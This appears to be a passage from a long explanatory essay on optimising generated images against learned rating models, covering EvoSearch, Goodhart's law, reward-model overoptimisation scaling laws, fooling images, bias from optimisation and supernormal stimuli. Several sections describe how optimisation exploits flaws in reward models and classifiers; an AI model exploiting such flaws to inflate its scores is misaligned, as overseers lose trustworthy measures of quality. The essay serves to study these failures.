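z′ = √(1 − β²) · z + β · ε

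where ε is fresh noise and β is 0.3. As in the mixtures that Willis and colleagues used, the squared weights add up to 1, which keeps the child on the Gaussian shell. For a half-finished picture, the program adds a little noise and lets the generator complete it again. It always finishes a picture before scoring it, keeps a few of the best candidates unchanged, and selects the other parents by tournament.

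He and colleagues tested EvoSearch on two image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Flux.1-dev, and two video generators, Wan and HunyuanVideo. For images, they measured success only with rating models and other automatic scores. For videos, they used a rating model called VideoReward as the fitness and hired professional annotators to judge the results for 200 prompts.

The annotators compared EvoSearch with two other ways of searching for a high VideoReward score. Best-of-N generates several videos from random noise and keeps the highest-scoring one. Particle sampling repeatedly copies the more promising half-finished videos and drops the rest. Overall, the annotators preferred EvoSearch in 51% of comparisons with best-of-N and best-of-N in 40%, and called 9% ties. Against particle sampling, EvoSearch won 49.5%, lost 37% and tied 13.5%.

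These advantages are modest. If each percentage reflects one verdict on each of the 200 prompts, EvoSearch had 102 wins and 80 losses against best-of-N, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Its clearest gain over best-of-N was in the quality of motion, where it won 44.5% of comparisons and lost 34%. The two were almost level on how well the video matched its prompt, with EvoSearch winning 29%, losing 27.5% and tying the rest.

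The comparison also leaves out ordinary, unsearched videos and covers only three methods that maximised the same rating model, so the annotators' judgements cannot show whether searching helped at all. But on prompts from the same collection, EvoSearch reached VideoReward scores 23% higher than best-of-N and 18% higher than particle sampling, and people liked its videos at least as much. Over that range, a higher predicted rating came with slightly more human approval, with no sign of overoptimisation.

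Automatic measures that the search did not use allow a partial comparison with unsearched videos. EvoSearch raised the average of these measures from 46.6 to 48.7 for the smaller version of Wan and from 47.6 to 49.5 for HunyuanVideo. Some individual scores fell, including Wan's for obeying basic physics, from 64.4 to 57.5. With HunyuanVideo, best-of-N and particle sampling both raised VideoReward but lowered the average of the other measures, to 45.9 and 44.6 respectively. A moderate search can therefore help, but a higher reward does not guarantee a better video.

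He and colleagues' most striking claims rest on weaker evidence. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that EvoSearch enabled Stable Diffusion 2.1, a much older and smaller system, to surpass GPT-4o at generating images. In the later conference version, they call the two comparable. Apart from selected examples, the comparison uses the scores that EvoSearch had been maximising, while GPT-4o's images were not optimised for them. The same problem affects the finding that a small Wan model with EvoSearch beat one ten times its size, scoring −0.15 against −1.24 on VideoReward. Only new human ratings of both generators' outputs could show which one people prefer.

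The table shows the main results. Except in the last row, each percentage is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the image found by the search to either an ordinary image from the same generator or the image the search started from.

| Study | Rating model | Images | Search | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roziere and colleagues | KonCept512 (technical quality) | Cats, horses, artworks | Best of 300 random images | 83.7%, 70.4%, 69.2% |
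| Roziere and colleagues | KonCept512 | Pokémon | Best of 20 random images | 0 of 24 |
| Roziere and colleagues | KonCept512 | Pokémon | 6,000 small mutations | 56.3% |
| Roziere and colleagues | Aesthetic model trained on AVA | Cats, artworks | Best of 300 random images | 47.1%, 55.7% |
| Hall and Yaman | NIMA (aesthetic quality) | Art | 100 small mutations | 51% |
| Hall and Yaman | NIMA | Art | 25 generations | 49% |
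| Hall and Yaman | None (five people's ratings) | Art | 25 generations | 60% |
| Nguyen and Htin | Face-beauty model | Photographs of faces | A few hundred iterations of CMA-ES | Not tested |
| He and colleagues | VideoReward | Videos | EvoSearch against best-of-N | 51% wins, 40% losses |

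## Why does the search drift toward exaggerated features?

When programs selected images by predicted rating, people liked the resulting cats better, were indifferent to Hall and Yaman's pictures, and disliked the dark, uniform Pokémon. No single fault in a rating model explains all three results. Several faults can misdirect a search, and each is easiest to see in a small invented example where we know both the true and predicted ratings.

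### Selection picks up errors

Suppose that the predicted rating is the human judgement plus an error, M = H + E. Among the generator's ordinary images, H and E follow bell curves and are independent of each other. Measure both from their averages, so that each has mean 0. An image can reach a high M because people would rate it highly or because the model overrates it, and the top scorer usually owes something to both. On average,

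expected H given M = M · var(H) / (var(H) + var(E))

The fraction is the slope of the best line for predicting H from M, which is the covariance of H and M divided by the variance of M. Because H and E are independent, the covariance is var(H) and the variance of M is var(H) + var(E). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same formula and show that it also holds approximately for small errors with other distributions.

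If both variances are 1, M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 images has an expected score of about 3.55. Its expected human judgement is half that, about 1.77. For the highest-scoring of 10,000 images, the figures are about 5.45 and 2.72. Searching a hundred times as many images adds 1.90 to the expected score but only 0.95 to the expected human judgement. With errors of this kind, a larger search still always raises the expected human judgement.

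Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same disappointment in business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than its estimate. They propose shrinking each estimate toward the average, with less reliable estimates shrunk more. In the example, this halves every score. The forecast becomes accurate, but the order of the images does not change, so the search picks the same image. Shrinking changes the choice only when the model is more reliable for some images than for others. An image with a score of 3 and an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while one with a score of 2.5 and an error variance of 0.25 shrinks to 2.0 and ranks higher.

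A rating model fitted to average ratings by least squares already does this shrinking. For a group of images that the network represents similarly, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the group's average human rating. With enough training data, images with a predicted rating of 70 will therefore have an average human rating of 70. This also holds for the top scorers in a batch, as long as the batch resembles the training images. If people's ratings fall while the predictions rise, there must be another cause.

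Poor accuracy on its own makes the human rating level off. If we measure H and M in standard deviations, the formula becomes ρM, where ρ is the correlation between them. In Roziere and colleagues' test, people preferred the best of 300 cats 84% of the time. Assuming bell curves and raters who always choose the image with the higher H, this implies a ρ of about 0.46. The real ρ would be somewhat higher if the raters' choices were noisy, but it is probably still well below the 0.92 that KonCept512 reached on photographs. For the aesthetic model, the 47% result implies a ρ of about zero, so almost everything that a search gains in M is error, and a longer search doesn't help.

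### Rare errors and errors that oppose quality

The steady rise of H depends on the model's errors following a bell curve. Suppose instead that the model is exactly right about 999 images in every 1,000 but overrates the remaining one by 10 points, regardless of its quality. The expected human judgement of the model's top-rated image is then about 2.27 in a batch of 100, but only about 1.37 in a batch of 1,000. The larger batch usually contains an overrated image, which gets the highest predicted rating even if it is mediocre.

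*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result for errors that are independent of quality. When such errors are heavy-tailed, very large ones become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. If quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the score required for selection then eventually returns expected quality to its starting level. With light-tailed errors, expected quality keeps rising without limit. The paper also examines two reward models for language and finds mostly light-tailed scores, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

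Independence is also a strong assumption, since a rating model may make its largest errors on particular kinds of image. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it. If H and E follow bell curves and have covariance c, the formula becomes

expected H given M = M · (var(H) + c) / (var(H) + var(E) + 2c)

This still rises with M whenever H varies more than the error. But if var(H) = 1, var(E) = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and images with higher scores are worse on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors occur mostly on the worst items and the quality of the selected items falls toward its minimum.

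In principle, a model could learn not to overrate such images, but only if it is trained on ratings of some of them. If one image in 1,000 is of this kind, a collection of 313 pictures, the size of the spider collection, has a 73% chance of containing none.

### Going beyond the rated images

A model can also be accurate on every image that people rated and still mislead a search that leaves their range. Let x be the size of a creature's fangs on some scale, and suppose that the true fear is

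H = 10x − 5x²

Larger fangs are more frightening up to x = 1, after which they begin to look comical. The rated pictures are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 0.8. The best-fitting straight line is about M = 0.53 + 6x, and within that range its correlation with the true fear is 0.986. The face-beauty model that Nguyen and Htin used reached 0.931 on held-out photographs, so the line would count as an excellent rating model.

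If the generator can produce fangs of any size up to 2, a search on M will go all the way to 2:

| Fang size x | Predicted fear | True fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 1.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| 2.0 | 12.5 | 0 |

The most frightening fangs are slightly larger than any in the rated collection, and enlarging them further makes the picture less frightening. But the predicted rating keeps rising at the same rate with fang size, so the search enlarges the fangs until it reaches the limit of what the generator can draw.

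The simplest explanation for why optimised images look exaggerated is that the model was fitted to ordinary collections, which contain many examples of slightly higher contrast or a slightly larger spider but few extremes. It can learn that more is better without learning where that stops being true. Evolution then compounds small changes, because each generation starts from the highest-scoring images of the last. If the fangs grow by 5% per generation, they double in about 14 generations.

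Pegler and colleagues' synthetic spiders fit this account well. One model's predictions averaged 157 on a 100-point fear scale, so they were on average at least 57 points too high, even if people would have given every image the maximum rating.

A more flexible model does not necessarily solve the problem. A curve with an x² term would recover the true relation here, but only because that relation has the same form. With noisy ratings, many curves fit equally well between 0 and 0.8 but predict very different ratings at 2.

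### Features that come along

A search can also exaggerate a feature that has no effect on the human judgement. Suppose that fear depends only on how threatening an animal looks, a, and not on how dark the picture is, b. In the rated pictures, however, threatening animals tend to appear in darker scenes, so a and b have a correlation of 0.6. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. The network can measure darkness exactly, but its measurement of threat, â, includes an independent error with variance 1.

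The best linear prediction has the form M = uâ + vb, where the weights satisfy 2u + 0.6v = 1 and 0.6u + v = 0.6. The solution is about

M = 0.39â + 0.37b

Darkness gets nearly as much weight as threat because it helps the network estimate what it can't measure well. On held-out pictures, using darkness raises the share of variance explained from 50% to 61%, so a developer comparing models by accuracy would choose the one that uses it.

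Using darkness to predict fear is sensible when choosing among existing pictures, because the dark pictures in the collection are more frightening on average. But a program that alters pictures can darken a picture of a kitten by three units, which raises its predicted fear by 1.1 without making it more frightening.

The generator can have a similar effect. If it was trained on photographs in which threat and gloom occurred together, a change to z that makes an animal more threatening may also darken the scene. A rating model unaffected by darkness would not prevent this.

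### When optimisation changes a person's race

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Bias at the End of the Score* that raising predicted ratings can change who appears in a picture. They used ReNO, a gradient-based method that adjusts the starting noise and includes an extra term to regulate it. They applied it with rating models including ImageReward, HPS, PickScore and CLIP to three fast image generators, SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

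The prompts described people by occupation, such as "a photo of a doctor", without mentioning race or gender. For each group, Abdel Magid and colleagues first looked for starting noise that produced, say, an Asian woman from that prompt. They then optimised the noise and compared the person's apparent race before and after. To classify each image, they compared its CLIP features with the average features of each of eight groups of portraits in the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race and gender.

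*Bias at the End of the Score* reports that, after optimisation, the classifier labelled as White 76.1% of images across all the non-White groups with ImageReward, 89.2% with HPS and 36.2% with CLIP. For images of Black people, the figure was more than 80% with both ImageReward and HPS. Images that started as White overwhelmingly stayed White. Optimising with ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the images of women to images of men.

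The generator's default appearance for an occupation does not fully explain these figures. Generators often have such a default, and the researchers had to search for noise that departed from it, so any disturbance might send the image back to the default, whatever the rating model scored highly. That would happen whether the score was being raised or lowered. When Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered it, however, the non-White groups mostly kept their apparent race, and with ImageReward and HPS more images of other groups changed to Black.

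The classifier is a weaker point because it relies on CLIP, and HPS is an adapted version of CLIP. Optimisation may therefore have moved some images toward the "White" features without an equally large visible change. Human ratings would show how often this happened. The published examples do show obvious changes, so I expect human ratings would change the exact percentages more than the conclusion.

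In another experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of similar images that differed mainly in the race and gender of the person shown. On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even when the accompanying text was unflattering, such as "dishonest". They did not test evolution, but an evolutionary algorithm keeps the highest-ranked images, so it would tend to favour White people too. How fast it would change a population of images is unknown.

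For many occupations, the scores also followed employment statistics, with higher scores for men in jobs that men mostly hold in the United States. The models had probably learned what a typical picture looks like and treated typicality as quality. In the training data, typical pictures may often be the well-made ones, much as dark pictures are often the frightening ones in the example above.

### Patterns that mean nothing to people

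In the examples so far, a person could see what the search was exaggerating. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images that networks classified with near certainty but people could not recognise. An image's fitness was a network's confidence that it belonged to a given class, such as starfish or baseball. The main network, AlexNet, had learned 1,000 classes from 1.3 million photographs.

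"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" compares two kinds of genotype. The first listed every pixel. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was 21.6%, but for 45 classes the search had found images that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. Many of these looked like television static. The second was a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. With this genotype, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations.

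Picbreeder uses the same kind of genotype, and its users had bred pictures that both people and AlexNet could recognise, so the genotype could produce recognisable objects. The main difference was that Picbreeder's users chose pictures that looked like something, while selecting by the network's confidence favoured any feature that separated one class from the others.

Some of the images make sense to a viewer who knows the class. The baseball had red stitching on white, and the starfish had the orange of the animal and the blue of the sea. Many images repeated one element. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had raised fitness a little. A photograph of a remote control has one grid of buttons, but for this network more buttons were more evidence of a remote control. This is also exaggeration, but of part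 of an object instead of the whole.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a classifier learns only where to draw boundaries between classes. The region on the starfish side of the boundary is far larger than the part occupied by real photographs of starfish, so an image deep inside that region can get high confidence without resembling any of those photographs. Rating models have a similar weakness, because training constrains their scores only near the rated images.

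Some of the flaws were specific to one network and others were shared. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images for one network and tested them on another that differed only in its random starting weights, the second gave the same label to 64% of them. Both networks were at least 99% confident about only 6% of the images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave matching labels to about a fifth of the images.

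They also retrained networks with the evolved images in a new "fooling" class. For a network that reads handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference, and evolution found new fooling images every time. For the photograph network, one round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images in the fooling class. It had apparently learned to spot the style of images this genotype produces, which helps against this particular search but is little evidence that the network would resist others.

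Later research has changed the interpretation. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reviews work on adversarial examples, which are ordinary photographs with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that the changes exploit patterns that do help predict the class but that people don't notice. They trained a network only on altered images with the wrong labels, such as birds altered to register as bicycles and labelled "bicycle", and it still classified normal photographs well. Such patterns would also explain why an image that fools one network often fools another, which would be surprising if each network had its own random flaws.

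Training can bring networks closer to human vision. In adversarial training, a program repeatedly searches for small changes to images that mislead the network, and the network learns to classify the altered images correctly. Guy Gaziv and colleagues trained networks this way and then altered photographs to change the networks' answers. The alterations were less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, yet they also changed what people reported seeing in brief viewings. Random alterations of the same size did not change people's reports.

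Successful attacks on these networks were therefore meaningful to a human viewer. But the result covers only limited changes to real photographs, and an evolutionary search can move much further from them. The 2014 images are good evidence that high confidence can be worthless far from the training data, though newer networks may not fail in the same way or as easily.

A generator also makes fooling images harder to reach, because most latent vectors produce something that looks like a picture, but it does not rule them out. When Ye and colleagues used gradients to search over the starting noise, they got fine, unnatural patterns even though every image had passed through the generator.

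### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

All of these are instances of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

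- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for noise, as in M = H + E.
- Extremal: selection reaches unusual cases where the relation between the score and the goal no longer holds.
- Causal: someone changes a feature that goes along with the goal but does not produce it.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, takes advantage of the measure.

Regressional error best explains the aesthetic models that left people indifferent, since selecting on a score with almost no relation to quality produces no change on average. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* fairly objects to calling this a breakdown, because the term suggests something going unexpectedly wrong, whereas here the measure was imperfect from the start. The distinction also matters in practice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional error the easiest kind to beat, by using Bayesian estimates, but that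 correction would not have fixed the problem of the larger fangs.

Extremal failures come in two types. In the fang example, the model was too simple to capture the true relation, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. In a change of regime, the model is right about the cases it learned from, but a different relation applies elsewhere. KonCept512's reversed ranking of the Pokémon seems to come from a change of regime, because we can learn little about faults in drawings from faults in photographs.

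Pegler and colleagues' two spider models probably failed in different ways. One produced spider-like shapes, which suggests that it extended a real relation too far. The other produced shimmering patterns, which are closer to fooling images. Both failures count as extremal, but training on more pictures of very frightening spiders might correct the first model and would probably do little for the second.

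The shift in apparent race is best described as a causal failure, because changing someone's race does not make a photograph better. The skin conductance run in Montreal may also be causal, if the search raised sweating through something other than threat. Hall and Yaman's blurry pictures are harder to classify. The failure was causal if NIMA had learned a correlation between blur and good photographs, but its scores for abstract art may have been mostly noise. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the different kinds of failure often occur together.

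None of these failures was adversarial, because an evolutionary algorithm only optimises the score it is given, but a person could use one to exploit that score deliberately. Nguyen and colleagues worried that someone could mislead a search engine about a web page's subject by adding background patterns that visitors wouldn't notice.

### The rise and fall of true quality

To see when selection stops helping, researchers need to measure true quality at many points during a search. Asking people each time would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people, in experiments with text. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, compared pairs of answers from a language model. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then selected answers by a smaller model's score and checked them with the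 gold model.

They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original one, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). For the best of n answers,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d = √KL, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

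The αd term corresponds to the bell-curve example. The best of 100 images has d = 1.90 and an expected M of 3.55, and the best of 10,000 has d = 2.87 and an expected M of 5.45. In both cases M is about 1.9 times d, so when errors are independent, quality rises almost linearly with d. Gao and colleagues attribute the downward bend, −βd², mainly to extremal failures. As selection strengthens, the answers become less like those the smaller model was trained on.

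With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates. It is still 1.16 at 60,000 candidates and returns to zero only at about 200 billion. Choosing the best of many random candidates is therefore a gentle form of optimisation. In reinforcement learning, where each update to the language model builds on the last, the divergence grew much faster, roughly with the square of the number of steps. The gold score followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d), but it also rose and then fell. Like reinforcement learning, evolution builds on earlier results, so it may pass the peak with far fewer candidates than random search would need.

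Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and a smaller decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model is not a person. Its architecture is similar to that of the models trained to imitate it, so they may all miss flaws that people would notice. Gao and colleagues also point out that real ratings can differ from what people want, which their setup does not capture.

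Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports declines beyond a critical point in many simulated tasks. *DiT-Reward* (2026) describes faces from image generators becoming frontal and rigid late in reinforcement learning.

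Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable result depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√min(ln c, K)

where c is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds ln c, further optimisation has nothing left to work with and may do harm. More data helps, but slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln c and so raises the limit by only about 41%.

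In their experiments, also on text and with a large model in place of human raters, the peak gold score fitted the square root of ln c with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. A formula using ln c without the square root did almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact shape. The theory also assumes that quality follows a bell curve, which may not be true of images in a generator's latent space.

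The tests with evolved images cover too few points to draw such a curve. An experimenter could draw one by saving the best image after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates in many separate runs, then having new people compare the images without knowing which came later. If their preference for later images levelled off, noise in the rating model would be enough to explain the levelling off. If they began to prefer earlier images, the search would have reached images that the model had not learned to rate.

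## Is the exaggeration the model's mistake or a human taste?

The explanations so far attribute exaggeration to faults in the rating model or the generator. But people may also respond more strongly to exaggerated features than to natural ones. In that case, even a search guided by a perfect rating model would exaggerate them. Both causes can affect the same picture, as in the invented example of the fangs, which became more frightening up to a point and then less so. For real images, nobody knows in advance where that point is, or whether there is one.

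### Supernormal stimuli

The idea of a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated artificial stimulus that can draw a stronger response than the natural one, comes from the study of animal behaviour. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill to get food. In the mid-twentieth century, the zoologist Niko Tinbergen offered chicks cardboard and wooden models and found that a thin red rod with white bands near the tip drew more pecks than a realistic gull's head. He also described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own.

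A common explanation is that natural selection only had to make the chick respond well to the bills it would meet. No gull has a bill like a striped rod, so responding more strongly to one never put the chick's ancestors at a disadvantage. Something similar happens when a model trained on ordinary pictures is given an extreme one, except that in the chick's case the animal itself does the judging.

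*Creepy cats and strange high houses*, a study of why some near-human figures look eerie, cites findings that makeup has a large positive effect on how attractive women look, even though it makes parts of the face less realistic, and that slightly enlarged eyes have a similar effect. The second finding covers only slight enlargement, so we can't tell from it how large the eyes can get before people start to dislike them.

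### Peak shift

Learning can also produce a preference for exaggeration. Suppose an experimenter rewards a pigeon for pecking at a light of one colour and teaches it not to peck at a light of a similar colour. When the pigeon then sees a range of colours, it often pecks most at a new one, shifted from the rewarded colour in the direction away from the unrewarded one. This is called peak shift.

The standard account, which *When time matters* (2026) traces to the psychologist Kenneth Spence, treats the pigeon's response as the difference between two curves. Reward creates a bell-shaped tendency to respond, centred on the rewarded colour, and the unrewarded colour gets a bell-shaped tendency to hold back. Let x be a colour's position on some scale, with the rewarded colour at 4 and the unrewarded one at 3. If the second curve is 80% as high as the first, the response is

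R(x) = exp[−(x − 4)²/2] − 0.8 · exp[−(x − 3)²/2]

| Colour x | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Response R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.80 | −0.19 |
| 4 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The response to the rewarded colour loses almost half its strength because that colour resembles the unrewarded one. A colour slightly further from the unrewarded one loses less, so the peak moves to about 4.45. Beyond that, the response falls, and it is nearly gone by 6. Peak shift therefore predicts a moderate exaggeration with a definite limit.

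The subtraction lowers the response to every colour, so it doesn't explain why pigeons trained this way often respond more vigorously than before. *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* mentions this effect, called behavioural contrast, together with peak shift. The size of the shift varies. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* reports only a weak one in bumblebees, which visited a stimulus just beyond the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded one itself. When unrewarded stimuli lie on both sides, the two tendencies to hold back should cancel out and leave the peak where it was.

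According to *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, people show peak shift when something hinders them from using a rule. Someone who has worked out that "longer is better" has no reason to stop at a moderate length. This makes people's responses to an evolved image hard to predict, since someone who decides that more fangs means more frightening may keep giving higher marks to be consistent.

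A rating model trained on people's choices between pairs of images learns from a similar contrast, between chosen and rejected images. It might overshoot for the same reason as the pigeon, even on a feature where people don't. An exaggerated image at the end of a search is therefore not evidence for either explanation.

### Caricature and art

In 1999, the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein used peak shift to explain caricature and much of art. Their example was a rat rewarded for choosing a rectangle over a square, which then responds even more to a longer, thinner rectangle. They suggested that a caricaturist does something similar by finding how a face differs from the average and enlarging the difference:

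caricature = average + k · (face − average), with k greater than 1

If the average nose is 5 cm long and the sitter's is 5.5 cm, a k of 1.5 gives a nose of 5.75 cm. Ramachandran and Hirstein thought the exaggerated face could excite the brain's mechanisms for recognising the sitter more than the real face does, and that artists exaggerate bodies, colours and movement to similar effect.

One objection is that the rat learned to respond through reward, and nobody is rewarded for telling the sitter's face from the average. A more serious one is that recognising a face easily is different from finding it beautiful. Anderson and Livingstone (2024), in *The effect of caricaturing on the esthetic appeal of familiar faces*, tested the link directly by using software to caricature photographs of celebrities. The more exaggerated the photograph, the less appealing people found it. Familiarity with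 the celebrity made no difference, although the theory might suggest it would.

This counts against peak shift as a general account of beauty, but it only concerns exaggerating what makes one person distinctive. *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* cites an experiment in which researchers blended attractive faces into a composite and caricatured it, and people found the result more attractive than an ordinary composite. A search guided by beauty ratings resembles this experiment because it also exaggerates whatever separates highly rated faces from the rest. So people may like at least some of the exaggeration it produces.

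### Images evolved by neurons

If exaggeration came only from errors in a learned model, it should disappear when a living visual system supplies the scores. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) evolved images using scores from macaque monkeys. Each image's score was how strongly one neuron, or a small cluster of neurons, fired in the inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps to recognise objects.

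Ponce and colleagues started with 40 images of random grey texture and showed each to the monkey for a tenth of a second. The ten images that drew the most firing went into the next generation unchanged, and a genetic algorithm made 30 more by recombining and mutating latent vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each run continued until the monkey stopped looking at the screen, which took one to three hours and up to 250 generations. The researchers also mixed in a fixed set of reference pictures to check whether the neurons were simply becoming more active.

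In 45 of 46 experiments, the response to the evolved images changed significantly, nearly always upward, while the response to the reference pictures stayed level or fell slightly. Each site's strongest response to an evolved image differed clearly from its strongest response to a natural one in 25 experiments, and the response to the evolved image was stronger in all but one of these. In the exception, the neurons fired slightly more for photographs of a member of the animal-care staff in a mask and gown.

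The researchers retested one neuron two days later, showing each image at least ten times. Images from late generations still made it fire more than images from early ones, which suggests the strong responses weren't luck. Of 2,550 natural pictures, those that drew the strongest responses from this neuron included monkeys' heads and torsos. Its evolved images showed a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller pink or brown shape with dark spots. Ponce and colleagues suggest that such images lie further along the directions the neuron is tuned to than anything the animal would normally see, as the theory of supernormal stimuli predicts.

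The effect isn't universal. In 21 of the 46 experiments, the best evolved and best natural images did not differ clearly, and the best natural image was only the best of those tested. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (Rose, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports 252 further runs, using CMA-ES and two monkeys, in the inferior temporal cortex and two other visual areas. The reference pictures were chosen because they already excited the neurons. Evolved images beat them at the earliest stage of visual processing in 97% of runs for one monkey and 89% for the other, but in only 61% and 55% in the inferior temporal cortex. Neurons there also needed more generations to reach half of their final response, 16 to 18 against 10 to 12, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap.

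The generator also affects how strange an evolved image looks. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used the same neurons to guide two searches at once, one with a generator that tends to make textures and one with a generator that makes realistic objects. At one site, the first search produced a brown curved surface and the second a bird-like creature on grass, whose neck had a similar curve. Both images excited the neurons about equally, as was true on average across the inferior temporal cortex. An image can therefore excite a neuron strongly without looking odd as a whole, and some of the oddness in the earlier experiments probably came from their generator.

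Wang and Ponce also found that some neurons' responses formed a bell-shaped curve around the evolved image, while others were still rising when the search ended. A rising curve may only mean that the search had not reached the feature that the neuron responds to most strongly. A human response that is still rising at the end of a run would be just as hard to interpret.

These experiments show that real visual neurons can fire more strongly for images unlike anything in nature than for natural ones. They don't show whether the monkeys liked or feared the images. Neuroscientists often talk about what neurons "like", but in a video about the 2019 paper from CBMM (2019), the research centre that helped to fund the work, co-author Gabriel Kreiman explains that this just means whatever triggers their firing. Rose and colleagues did link the evolved images to behaviour, since the images' features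 resembled the parts of natural scenes that the monkeys chose to look at. But animals look at things they fear as well as things they like. In the Montreal experiment, images evolved using sweat responses were no more frightening than random ones, which shows that a bodily response can be a poor guide to feeling.

### Art as optimised sensation

In *Sensory Optimization*, a paper on the cognitive science of art, Owain Evans (2019) argues that artists have always run this kind of search. They try marks on a surface, look at the effect, and keep what works on their own visual system. The result evokes real things, such as people or landscapes, in another medium. It is also a superstimulus, which means it excites the viewer's visual system more than ordinary sights do.

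Evans's evidence comes from networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. Deep Dream, a program released in 2015, alters a picture to make one layer of such a network respond more strongly. It turned the meatballs in one photograph into dogs' heads, because the network had learned to tell 120 breeds of dog apart. The artist Tom White evolved simple abstract prints that networks label as everyday objects, and people can often see the resemblance too. Evans argues that if a network trained on almost no art can produce something art-like by optimising its own responses, people may not have needed a special instinct for art either.

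A painter cannot calculate gradients and can add only one stroke at a time. Evans thinks people make up for this by planning and by learning from each other, so the search can extend across a whole tradition. Medieval painters, for example, made only small changes to earlier Madonnas.

He concedes that this works less well for art that conveys ideas or first-hand experience, such as what it is like to fight in a war. A network trained only to name objects also can't be used to optimise images for sadness or fear, so he proposes training one on people's emotional responses to photographs. Such a network would be a rating model, with the weaknesses already described.

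In the comments on Evans's forum post *Neural nets as a model* (2019), Charlie Steiner objected that much art is social or linguistic, or relies on the audience thinking about it, and that a search for strong responses leaves this out. Another commenter, Vaniver, thought that people understand stick figures partly because they have a history of using such figures to communicate. Evans replied that his model was meant to capture only some properties of art.

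Steiner also suspected that researchers had adjusted Deep Dream until its pictures looked good. If so, human taste helped shape the pictures, so their appeal is weaker evidence that exciting a visual system is enough to please a viewer. Evans answered that the adjustment was very simple. Even if he is right, people's fascination with Deep Dream shows only that superstimuli can be striking. Neither Evans nor his critics measured whether people liked pictures more as the network's response rose.

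### Why do AI-generated faces look attractive?

Ratings of AI-generated faces are more direct evidence of what people like. Nautilus reports a 2026 experiment in which three plastic surgeons rated 50 AI-generated women's faces and 50 photographs of real models. The AI faces averaged 7.8 out of 10 and the photographs 6.9, although nobody had asked the generators for attractive faces. One AI picture came from the prompt "young ugly female face". The surgeons were not told that some faces were artificial, but they said they suspected it.

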